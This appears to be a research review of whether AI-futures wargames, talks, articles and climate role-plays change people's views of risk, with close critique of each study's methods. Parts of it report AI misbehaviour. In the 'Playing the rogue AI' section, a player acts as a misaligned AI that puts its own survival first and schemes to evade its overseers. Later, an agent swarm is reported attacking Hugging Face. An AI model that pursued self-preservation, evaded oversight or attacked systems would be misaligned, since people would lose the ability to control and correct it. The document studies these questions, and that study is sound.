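The interactive group's overall scores improved significantly on three of the four topics. On the datasets topic, they rose from 0.53 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect score. This gain may not be due to the tutorial, because people who had no tutorial also improved, from 0.46 to 0.58. They may have learned from the first test or become used to the questions. On the language models topic, all three groups got worse on some measures.

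Zhao and colleagues then compared the three groups, adjusting for scores on the first test. People who read the PDF scored 0.01 lower than the interactive group and people with no tutorial scored 0.04 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the tutorials had made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 0.04 or more about 13% of the time. Interactivity could still have a benefit, since the margin of error includes an advantage of about 0.10 over no tutorial. On questions about other topics, the interactive group did significantly better than the group with no tutorial, but not significantly better than the PDF readers.

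Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy". That claim fits the gains within the interactive group better than it fits the comparison between groups. They tested literacy and did not ask how likely or worrying people found any AI disaster. They also tested people straight after the lesson, so they don't know how long the learning lasted.

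### A minimum design for busy officials

Employers often resist control groups. In *Changes in research competency of public health personnel*, researchers in Thailand explain why they had no control group for a staff training programme. No organisation would release extra staff just for comparison, managers thought it unfair to assign places at random, and trained and untrained colleagues would have talked to each other in their shared offices.

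An exercise organiser can avoid most of these objections by giving participants the same programme in different orders. Suppose 24 officials come for a day. A week earlier, they answer a two-minute online survey under a private code. It asks how concerned they are about losing control of an AI system, what percentage chance they give to a serious incident by a stated year, and which of two policies they prefer. It also asks one factual question and how concerned they are about something the game doesn't cover, such as a pandemic. If concern about pandemics rises as much as concern about AI, the day has probably made people more anxious in general, or more willing to choose high numbers.

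On the day, the organisers draw lots to split the officials into two groups of twelve. One group plays a short game and holds the debrief, while the other hears a briefing on the same facts. Everyone repeats the survey before lunch. These answers give a fair comparison of the game with the briefing, because each group has done only one of them so far. After lunch, the groups swap.

Three months later, the officials answer the survey again, with an added question about anything they have done since, such as changing an emergency plan. Comparing these answers with the first survey shows whether they have stayed different, but not whether the game, the briefing or the news caused the difference.

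In a group of 24, a job title can be enough to identify someone, so the survey should leave out job, department and age. Someone other than the facilitator should collect the answers and publish only group results. The organisers should also report how many people answered each round of the survey, and whether those who dropped out had started with different views from those who stayed.

One such day could reveal only a large effect. With twelve people in each group and the same spread as before, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Organisers could reduce the margin by asking identical questions at every session and combining the answers. Intelligence Rising's facilitators ran 43 sessions in four years. That many sessions, with ten players in each, would reduce the margin to about 0.2 points. The true margin would be somewhat wider because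 people who play in the same room influence one another.

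## What is known about players of AI futures games?

Intelligence Rising would have suited a survey of this kind well, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report only what its three facilitators noticed. They say the team has also evaluated the game's effect with its participants, and in February 2025 they described the write-up as forthcoming. Twenty months later, it does not seem to have appeared as a paper, although the organisers could have released it somewhere less visible. A small team could run such a survey. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard that was not a game.

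The remaining evidence is the facilitators' testimony and a handful of accounts from other exercises. It can't show how many players changed their minds, but it is more useful for seeing which beliefs changed and what those players already believed.

### What the facilitators wrote down

Shahar Avin ran 20 of the 43 games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. The games lasted almost 200 hours in total. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each one, recording the date, the group, any rule changes and what happened from the early stages to the end. On the form, the team also asked them to rank how prominent eleven themes had been, including agreements between states, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers.

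The facilitators completed the form for 17 games and wrote a client report for about a quarter of all games. At least 15 or so games had neither document, and for those the facilitators probably relied on memories up to four years old. The 17 games may not be typical, since a tired facilitator is more likely to write up a dramatic session than a dull one.

Alexander Saeri, the only author of the paper who had not run any of the games, organised the collection of lessons. He gave each of the three facilitators a summary of that facilitator's own forms, and each then answered three questions alone: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their views. Saeri put the answers on virtual sticky notes, which the facilitators sorted into groups and discussed.

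Having people write their answers alone is sensible because it stops the most confident person from setting the agenda. But these three had been exchanging views for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

The larger problem for studying players is that the forms describe only events in the game. A form could record that the Chinese team launched a cyberattack, but not whether the player who ordered it left the game thinking such attacks were more likely.

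The facilitators noticed that people who met in person were often more engaged than those online, who were more easily distracted by email. In-person players also tended to be more inventive, because arguing with teammates in the same room produced more creative moves. If a game changes beliefs by engaging people, the eight fully remote games should have changed their players' beliefs less. This is a guess, because the facilitators compared only how people played and how the stories turned out. They found no direct effect of the format on the stories.

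### How the facilitators' own views changed

By 2024, the facilitators had become more concerned about races to build advanced AI and about military conflict. They also agreed on five messages that policymakers needed to hear. One was that AI can destabilise society long before it reaches its most advanced forms. Another was that a few companies, and the states that govern them, have far more power than anyone else to steer AI's development.

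Few people have sat through as many of these games as the facilitators, so if games change beliefs, theirs should be among the first to change. But the facilitators were also following the news. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through the period, and worry about AI spread well beyond specialists. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a growing consensus on the need to solve alignment (getting AI systems to act on appropriate values) before anyone deploys the most powerful systems, which they say did not exist when they created the game in 2019. A researcher who had never played would probably also have been more worried in 2024 than in 2020.

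The facilitators' message about concentrated power shows how hard it is to separate the influence of the games from that of real events. In the early game, power was concentrated through talent, because the designers could see the best researchers gathering at DeepMind. The facilitators have since come to see computing power as a dominant factor. They cite the real market, where wealthy firms are competing for chips and smaller companies such as Anthropic have found larger partners. The games may have sharpened this view, but it seems to have come from the market. Similarly, when they argue that regulators always lag behind technology, they cite the history of cars and social media as well as what they saw players do.

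The third question asked the facilitators how their views had changed. The answers rely on memory, because the procedure included no record of what the facilitators thought in 2020.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their biases. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they accept that they push its stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". They recruit new facilitators through their own professional networks, which limits the range of people who make the rulings. At least one of their findings, that companies outpaced governments in most games, may partly reflect the game's design, since they built it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early.

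The facilitators' list of biases doesn't mention money, although clients paid for 22 of the games. People who sell a workshop have some reason to believe that it teaches something true. The facilitators could still be right about AI races, but their change of mind is weak evidence that the games caused it, and even weaker evidence of how the games affect people who play once, for an afternoon.

### Playing the rogue AI

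Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, is a more typical player, though not a typical member of the public. In 2025 he described joining a dozen people around a conference table to play through the scenario in *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems help build their own successors and surpass humans by the end of 2027. One participant played the US president, another played the entire AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable every round.

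Adler presents this as an experience that changed how he thinks. He writes that it gave him a perspective on what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. This is a belief about how such a system might behave, not about how likely anyone is to build one.

On the second point, his view had little room to change, because he already believed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The game could hardly have given him evidence on the question, because a dice roll decided that his character would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

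Adler also points out that he is not a superintelligence, and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. If a player in this role outwits the other players with merely human plans, he might conclude that the defences are weak. If he fails, he can tell himself that a real superintelligence would have found a better plan. Either result can therefore give a thoughtful player reasons to worry more, but hardly any to worry less. Even the conclusion that the defences are weak depends on who played the president and how generous the facilitator was.

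Self-persuasion could also have had an effect. A person who spends hours thinking of ways for an AI to get past its overseers is arguing, in his own words, that an AI could do this.

### An agreement that fell apart

A group who played Intelligence Rising online later published their recollections, together with the facilitator's summary. Because several people described the same session, readers can compare what each of them learned with what happened.

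The American team spent much of the game negotiating an agreement to stop most research on more powerful AI and to share research on safety. China and the two companies, Alphabet and Tencent, eventually signed, while the Chinese player secretly built up his ability to carry out cyberattacks. When China seemed close to winning, one of the two American players agreed to let Alphabet break the agreement by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly began work towards artificial general intelligence. The Americans had already used both of their actions for that turn, and the player pulled his hair for the two minutes or so he had to respond.

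China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States replied with nuclear weapons, and the game ended with a Chinese-led world government.

The American player already knew the subject well and had started the game hoping to set up an international institution for AI safety. He wrote that it was unnerving to discover how easily he had given up on cooperation. He also said that he had gained, for the first time, a visceral sense of how a few minutes of confusion could end in catastrophe. He came away with a new belief about people under pressure, including himself, and it made him more worried.

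Some of that lesson came from the game's rules. A real president who learned that a company had broken a treaty would not have to wait two years for the next turn to respond. The player noticed another problem with the rules, which let one side win or everyone lose but gave no way for everyone to win together. He would have liked a version that allowed this.

The Chinese player drew a more cynical lesson. He thought that politicians who hide their intentions and make token gestures of goodwill can outmaneuver those who are open about their good intentions. He had done this himself when he redrafted the agreement, leaving out a promise not to hack other countries, and the American player signed without noticing. But he had played before and thought this gave him an unfair advantage. He also recalled the facilitator telling him that other countries would condone the use of military force. With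 a less experienced player or a stricter ruling, the openly cooperative side might have done better, which would have suggested the opposite lesson.

The Chinese player thought Alphabet's determination to keep its lead was quite realistic for a company in its position. But the person playing Alphabet called doing his research openly his biggest mistake in the game. He had wanted to do it in secret but didn't properly understand how secret moves worked. The facilitator agreed that the open violation was less realistic and admitted that it had caught him off guard. The violation was partly the result of a new player's confusion about the rules, so anyone who left before the players discussed their moves could have come away with a false belief about how AI companies behave.

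### Animal advocates in Warsaw

Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played an AI futures game in Warsaw in September 2025. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that the organisers adapted the *AI 2027* exercise to find out whether the movement's strategies would survive rapid progress in AI. They chose players for their potential influence on the movement and gave them roles that suited their expertise. The roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media.

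The three-hour game went badly for the campaigners. In the first of four rounds, the United States banned cultivated meat. China exported an AI-assisted system for raising caged chickens, and large protests across Africa barely affected demand for the cheap meat. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming and briefly had some success. Then American companies developed artificial general intelligence, which made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. By the last round, the great powers were preparing for war.

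The organisers asked for candid reflections and published a selection in paraphrase. One player concluded that the movement's usual methods lost all their power and had no time to work, and said this had "updated my view" of how quickly the opportunity to influence the future for animals was closing. Another wanted the movement to stop relying on what had worked over the past ten years. A third said only that the game had made them sad.

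These players knew a great deal about campaigning for animals. Sentient Futures does not report what they thought about AI beforehand, so it is unclear how much their views changed. The beliefs that changed were about urgency and tactics. The first player became more pessimistic about the time left, and the first two players both became less confident in familiar methods.

A game is a good way to teach the lesson about the strike. Once someone has pointed out that workers lose their leverage when AI can replace them, campaigners can examine the argument themselves, and whether it holds doesn't depend on who won the game. The lesson about time is less reliable, because a campaign that needs ten years to change public opinion was unlikely to succeed in four rounds, whatever happened with AI. The organisers say that next time they would make players spend more of their moves on animals and fewer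 on the AI race.

In the game, a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the US president. The next day, the American political activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in real life, and Sentient Futures writes that game events which had seemed outrageous now felt less implausible. The organisers sent out their feedback form after the game. Anyone who filled it in after hearing about Kirk was responding to his killing as well as to the fictional attempt, and no wording of the questions could have separated the two.

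Sentient Futures doesn't report how many of the 19 returned the form or how many shared the view that time was running out. At least one player had changed their mind, and possibly most had.

### Exercises that ask for a recommendation

RAND has been running a series called Day After AGI, in which participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Each scenario combines an immediate emergency for American security or the economy with a sign that AI is on its way to transforming society, and participants must recommend what the government should do.

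Players' recommendations don't show how likely they think a scenario is. A group that proposes taking control of a data centre after a fictional AI attack has said what it would do if such an attack happened, but its members could all think the attack very unlikely. RAND would have to ask players about their beliefs separately.

Peter Huang's remark about the missing plan, made after the Washington exercise, has a similar limit, because he could have made it even if he thought the crisis improbable. The remark is public because the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the exercise, chose to quote it. The institute also introduced the subject with its own research before play began, which may account for part of what participants learned.

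### Players who shrugged

Some players mainly had fun. In *AGI development role playing game*, someone who had played Intelligence Rising with members of several effective altruism groups calls it "very entertaining" and hopes that others will try it. The writer also recommends that players already have a basic understanding of AI development and the risks of artificial general intelligence. This is reasonable advice for a smooth game, but following it excludes the people with the most to learn.

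Another player had tried two similar games, one lasting an hour and a half and the other, run by the team behind *AI 2027*, lasting more than six hours, and thought they had learned about as much from the short one. The player found both frustrating because the results of a clever strategy depended on the facilitator's quick rulings, and wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately. This is only one person's impression, but if it is typical, much of what players learn may come early, perhaps even from the briefing, and the later hours may mostly add drama.

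Accounts by people who became less worried after a game are hard to find. Few players may react this way, or those who do may not write about it, since feeling slightly better gives them little to write about. Organisers who want to show that an exercise mattered also have little reason to quote such reactions. A game could plausibly reassure people, though. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list international agreements among the developments that kept recurring in their games. Players often found these agreements fragile, but someone whose treaty held to the end might well have left less worried.

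Existing accounts tend to describe feelings, and people describe real events in the same way. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a first-person account by someone who had followed arguments about AI risk for years and found some of them intellectually convincing, but privately doubted that a serious loss of control was plausible within a few years. The attack made the danger feel real to them for the first time.

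That sounds very like the American player's visceral sense of how things could go wrong. But the attack actually happened, so it was evidence about what AI systems do, whereas half a dozen people using dice made up the collapse of the treaty. The attack would also make it hard to interpret any survey of players that began before July 2026 and ended afterwards, unless it had a control group.

### What the players already believed

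Selection is a problem for all of this evidence, but the figure of 39 games with expert players may overstate how expert the players were, because some of those games had only a couple of experts. The facilitators say that players' backgrounds ranged from a layperson's knowledge to expertise, with most of the variation between games. Many players probably had something to learn about AI.

Some players may already have been worried about AI risk, leaving the games less room to increase their concern. Between a fifth and a half of all players may have taken part at effective altruism conferences, where interest in AI risk is already high. The five games at these conferences were large enough to account for 100 to 300 players, and the other 38 games, at their usual size, add roughly 300 to 450.

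Players' expertise also doesn't show how worried they are about AI. An engineer at an AI company may know far more about the technology than a student at a conference game and be far less concerned about it. A game might teach the engineer nothing about how models work but still change her view of how governments would react to them. Counting experts therefore doesn't show how much players' views could have changed. That would have required asking players how worried they were when they arrived.

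The most informative players may be people who came because their colleagues did. In the 38 games outside conferences, an existing group arranged for its members to play. Whoever proposed the session presumably cared about AI already, but an underwriter at one of the two insurance companies might have come just because it was on the calendar. Her views would be a better guide to how a busy official might respond than those of someone who chose to spend part of a conference weekend on AI risk.

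## How much do talks, debates and reading shift views of AI risk?

A four-hour game needs a dozen participants and a facilitator who knows the subject. A talk can reach a full lecture hall in an hour, and an article can reach anyone who opens it. If talks and articles raise people's estimates of AI risk as much as a game does, organisers need some other reason to run the game.

### An hour at Harvard

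On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to the Harvard event to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent about 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand. One was that language models might understand human goals fairly well because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

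Attendees answered the same anonymous poll before and after the event. They estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports results for the 89 people who answered both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

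The change in risk estimates looks about three times as large by the median as by the mean. The median is the answer of the middle person, here the 45th of 89. Because people chose ranges, the median could only stay where it was or jump a whole range, which is 20 points in the middle of this scale. If 44 people had put the risk above 60% before the event, and one more person then went from 59% to 61%, the median would have jumped from 50% to 70%, and the mean would have risen by 0.2 points.

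Twenty-nine people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same range. The mean is the better summary, but it is also rough, because someone who went from 41% to 59% counts as not having moved.

Kestin and Soares had no control group. That matters less than in most surveys of this kind, since little news breaks in an hour, but the short interval doesn't rule out a demand effect, as they acknowledge. They were also reporting on their own event, and they did not poll anyone again later, so the extra six points may have faded within days.

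The audience was also unusual, since people who attend an evening event about a book with that title are likely to be worried already. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Part of the gap is probably due to the wording, because the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded.

### Newcomers moved most

In the poll after the event, respondents also reported how much they had heard or read about these arguments before that day. Of the 15 who had heard a little, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who chose "expert level", two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

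The 20 percent is two people out of ten, too few to show that talks reassure experts. People who say they know the arguments very well also may not be experts. The general pattern is better supported, because the share of people moving up fell steadily as familiarity rose.

Before the event, familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship with people's estimates, so newcomers had about as much room to move upward as anyone else. They probably raised their estimates because the arguments were new to them. By the end, they tended to give higher estimates than the people who knew the subject best. They might have responded to the evidence faster than experts who were set in their views, or they might have heard a strong case before hearing its flaws. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

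Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really changed their minds rather than becoming more confused. But a persuasive talk that was wrong would also raise both.

### Articles and short messages

Single news items seem to have effects of about the same size. In *AI X-risk in the News*, an older set of surveys, the average estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by about 8 points after an item from *The Economist* or a Fox News video, and by about 4 points after a Fox News article. *Paper summary* describes a related study that also had no control group.

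In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks. At Harvard, an hour of talk and discussion led only a third of people to raise their risk estimates. Wilson's participants may have been newer to the subject, and concern is easier to change than a probability estimate. But much of the gap probably arose because Wilson asked people to judge how their own concern had changed.

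The research group AI Impacts came closer to a proper trial in 2024. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 people, 500 of them in the main poll, estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments (one of which was a control), and then estimated it again. The pollsters call their work "small and scrappy", and they did not check it carefully for errors. A reader who commented on the AI Impacts blog pointed out that adding counterarguments had dramatically reversed the shift. If so, a short text can make people more or less worried depending on whether it includes a counterargument, which suggests that their new estimates are not very firm.

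The tone of a message also affects how it shifts views. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about existential risk from AI raised perceived risk, relative to a control group, more than hopeful or mixed messages did. But the hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most. An organiser who measured only perceived risk would therefore have chosen the wrong message for building support.

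In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and communications, tested what would move people to act. They showed 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last of six themes. This ranks the messages by appeal, not by how much they change views of risk. A message can change someone's estimate of the risk without making them want to sign a petition.

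They also note that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI has stayed fairly steady in polls, at about 60%. If each article added several lasting points to its readers' estimates, three years of headlines after ChatGPT's release might have raised that figure. Perhaps most of the effect fades, or most people never read the articles.

### Eighty hours of argument

Long debate has done little to narrow disagreement about AI risk among informed people. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters,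 generalists with an exceptional record of predicting events.

For eight weeks, sceptics of AI risk and people worried about it read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

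Even the five-point fall was partly due to outside events. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics and the worried group understood each other well enough to summarise each other's arguments. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different outlooks. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

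The institute also asked participants to look for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could operate on their own. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The groups were much closer on a broader question than on catastrophe before 2100. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that extinction or another severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, would occur within the next thousand years.

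Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe an earlier tournament with a similar result in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). Specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much.

Scholars in other fields seem a little more willing to change their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers researchers who had worked with a rival on a disputed theory. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their rival's did. But these researchers could run new studies together, while the AI forecasters were mostly arguing about events decades away. Crisis simulations give players new events to argue about, although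 those events are invented.

### What to expect from newcomers and experts

The table compares changes in estimated risk. The questions differed, so only large differences mean much.

| Format and audience | Time spent | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One news article or video, general public | Minutes | Mean up about 4 to 8 |
| Harvard event, little prior familiarity (15 people) | About an hour | Mean up 12 |
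| Harvard event, moderate familiarity (31) | About an hour | Mean up 10 |
| Harvard event, a great deal of familiarity (32) | About an hour | Mean up 3 |
| Harvard event, self-described experts (10) | About an hour | Mean down 4 |
| Adversarial collaboration, worried experts (11) | 31 hours | Median down 5 |
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptics (11) | 80 hours | Median up 0.02 |

The sceptics spent the most time and changed their views the least, but the long hours were probably not the reason. The institute had chosen its participants because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics' estimates of the risk started so close to zero that they could hardly fall.

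An hour-long talk and discussion can raise newcomers' estimates of AI risk by roughly ten points. A simulation that raises first-time players' estimates by the same amount has only matched the talk, at greater expense. Well-read players' estimates will probably change little in either direction.

A game's average result can therefore depend heavily on who plays. Suppose a game has the same effect as the Harvard event at each level of familiarity, and the players are four newcomers and eight people who know the subject very well. The average estimate rises by 6 points, and the newcomers account for two-thirds of the rise. With twelve newcomers, the average rises by 12 points. Organisers should report results by prior familiarity and ask about it before play. The Harvard attendees reported theirs afterwards, when an hour of unfamiliar arguments could have made them realise how little they had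 known.

Job titles are a poor guide to how well people know the arguments about AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable) agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Knowing the term may not have caused the difference, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about overseeing it. But an engineer who builds AI systems can evidently be new to the arguments about their risks, and so can an official who has managed several national emergencies.

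It will be especially hard for a game to change the views of people like the institute's sceptics. They doubted that AI would advance so fast and develop dangerous goals, and a crisis scenario usually has to assume both from the start.

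## What have climate role-plays done to players' beliefs?

Climate change, like advanced AI, is an uncertain danger that no country can deal with alone, and researchers have studied its role-plays far more thoroughly. They have surveyed thousands of players before and after climate games, but nobody seems to have published such a survey for Intelligence Rising. Climate games are therefore the best available guide to how a simulated negotiation about a global threat affects its players. One important difference is that the best-known climate games use a computer model based on published science to work out the results of players' decisions, while most AI games leave this to the facilitator.

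### How World Climate works

World Climate imitates the UN climate negotiations. Climate Interactive, the organisation behind it, says in *World Climate Simulation* that a session takes two to three hours and suits 8 to 50 people, although organisers can adapt it for as many as 500.

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest description of a session and reports the largest published test of the game. Players join one of six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, the other developed countries or the other developing countries. Each delegation gets a two-page memo about its emissions, goals and public opinion at home. The facilitator, playing the UN Secretary-General or the head of the UN climate secretariat, gives a short talk on climate change and what to expect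 if emissions continue on their present course.

Each delegation then decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall, and by what percentage a year. It also decides how much effort to put into protecting and planting forests, and how much money to give to or ask from a fund for poorer countries. The delegations bargain face to face, and a speaker for each announces its pledge to the room.

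The facilitator types the pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model that runs in about a second on a laptop, and everyone sees the resulting temperature in 2100. The goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. In the experience of Rooney-Varga and colleagues, the first-round pledges always miss this goal and often lead to about 3.3°C of warming.

In many sessions, the first pledges make global emissions peak between 2030 and 2040 and then fall slightly. Players expect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to fall too, and they tend to be surprised when the screen shows it still rising. The facilitator explains this by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. Emissions are the tap, and the oceans, plants and soils that absorb carbon dioxide are the drain. Water runs in about twice as fast as it drains, so turning the tap down a little only makes the bath fill more slowly.

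The delegations see maps of flooded coastal cities and other effects of the warming projected under their pledges. They then negotiate again, and the facilitator runs the model on their new pledges. If there is time, they do a third round before the debrief.

### Two thousand players

Rooney-Varga and colleagues analysed 39 sessions held between September 2015 and October 2017, in which 2,042 people took part. Participants ranged in age from 11 to over 75 and included American secondary-school pupils, German business students and Nigerian professionals. The sessions took place in eight countries according to the abstract, but the list of sessions has nine. Players answered one survey before the game and another after it, each within a few minutes to several days of playing.

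The analysis included only 42% of the players. These 858 people had never played before, answered at least 80% of the questions both times, and filled in two forms that the researchers could match. The table shows their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the survey measured | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that people cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
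| Knowing its effects | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Solving the bathtub problem | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

"Urgency" combines worry, fear, guilt, anger, alarm and how much the issue matters to the player. It rose by 0.05, or a fifth of a step on a five-point scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the average player felt more urgency after the game than about 65% of players had felt before it. "Hope" covers feeling hopeful and empowered. Players became slightly more worried and slightly more hopeful at once. None of these measures estimates how likely a climate disaster is.

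The study had no control group. The two surveys were close together, so outside news probably explains little of the change, but players may have wanted to please the people running the session. An average-sized effect of this kind, known as a demand effect, would account for the whole rise in hope and over half the rise in urgency. Wanting to please would do less to improve answers to the bathtub problem, which has a right answer. But people often do better on a test the second time, as some people without a tutorial did in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Rooney-Varga and colleagues accept that the first survey may have primed players, and they suggest comparing the game with more traditional communication in future. Some of them helped to develop C-ROADS, and they ran many of the sessions.

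Research on climate role-plays handles selection better than any available research on AI games. For about 44% of the players, the game was a compulsory part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change. They changed about as much as the volunteers did, so the results don't depend on recruiting people who were already interested.

The claim that the game works best on people who start out unconcerned is weaker. Among the third of players who began with the least urgency, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Among the third who began with the most, it fell from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute the difference to a ceiling effect, and conclude that the game was effective for people who began with little knowledge or engagement. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. If the game raised everyone's score by 0.045, and ordinary variation between two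 surveys moved the bottom third up by 0.055 and the top third down by the same amount, the averages would come out exactly as they did. That 0.045 rise is also close to the average gain across all players, and the figures for hope and intention fit the same explanation. So the unconcerned players may have gained no more from the game than anyone else.

Rooney-Varga and colleagues also found that players whose sense of urgency or hope rose most tended to report the largest increases in their intention to act and the most desire to learn more. Gains in knowledge had no such connection. The researchers take this as evidence against the "information deficit" theory, which holds that people would act if they had the facts. It might be, but players rated their own urgency, hope and intention on the same form. A player who left excited could have rated all three higher, while excitement would not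 have helped with the factual questions.

### Players who oppose regulation

Americans who dislike government regulation are more likely than others to doubt climate science, so their results help show whether a game can reach people who start out unsympathetic. About 160 of the American players said they were somewhat or strongly opposed to the government regulating the free market. Before the game, 65% of them knew that people cause climate change, compared with 86% of those who favoured regulation. Afterwards, 82% of opponents and 91% of supporters knew this. Urgency rose from 0.70 to 0.77 among opponents, or half a standard deviation, and from 0.76 to 0.80 among supporters.

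Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation here, because the researchers sorted people by their opinion of regulation and not by how worried they were at the start. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups on these measures after the game, but they had set a very strict threshold for significance because they ran 104 tests, and a gap of nine percentage points remained on the question of what causes climate change. Most of the American sessions also took place in schools, universities and business schools, and students who dislike regulation may be easier to persuade than politicians who have campaigned against it.

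When the paper came out, MIT Sloan's press release *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018) reported that 81% of participants had become more motivated to combat climate change, whatever their politics. That matches the sum of the 40% who said after the game that their motivation had increased a lot and the 41% who said it had increased a little. Participants hadn't rated their motivation beforehand, so the figure has the usual weakness of relying on people to judge their own change. The nearest before-and-after measure, intention to act, rose from 0.81 to 0.85. Both results are positive, but a reader of the press release would probably imagine a much bigger effect.

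### Later studies, and whether the effect lasts

The same group has since concentrated on En-ROADS, a newer model that players use to compare how much different measures would limit warming. *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from 1,246 participants in a role-play called the Climate Action Simulation. It reports gains in knowledge and engagement that lasted for six months. As in 2018, the gains did not depend on players' backgrounds or political values.

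Six months is much longer than most studies of games wait, and a change that lasts that long is harder to dismiss as brief excitement after playing. But the people who answer a survey six months later may be those the game impressed most. The evidence about behaviour also relies on players' own explanations. According to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), many participants took real climate actions that they attributed to the simulation. Some might have taken the same actions anyway, and asking people about a game can easily lead them to credit it.

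Other programmes have had more trouble making action last. The young adults in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* took an educational programme without a role-play and became more involved in collective climate action, but this increase had faded by three months. The researchers concluded that people need support afterwards, such as contact with climate organisations. A simulation might do better because it is more memorable, or its players may have been reporting easier actions, such as turning off the lights, which take less support than joining a campaign.

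Interviews with players help explain how World Climate can change players' beliefs, but not how often it does. The MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative describes a study of high school and college students from disadvantaged backgrounds who had played the game. The researchers focused on those whose sense of urgency had risen most, and these students attributed the change to the simulation. They also reported more "collective efficacy", a belief that people acting together can make a difference. Students whose urgency had not changed might have described the game quite differently.

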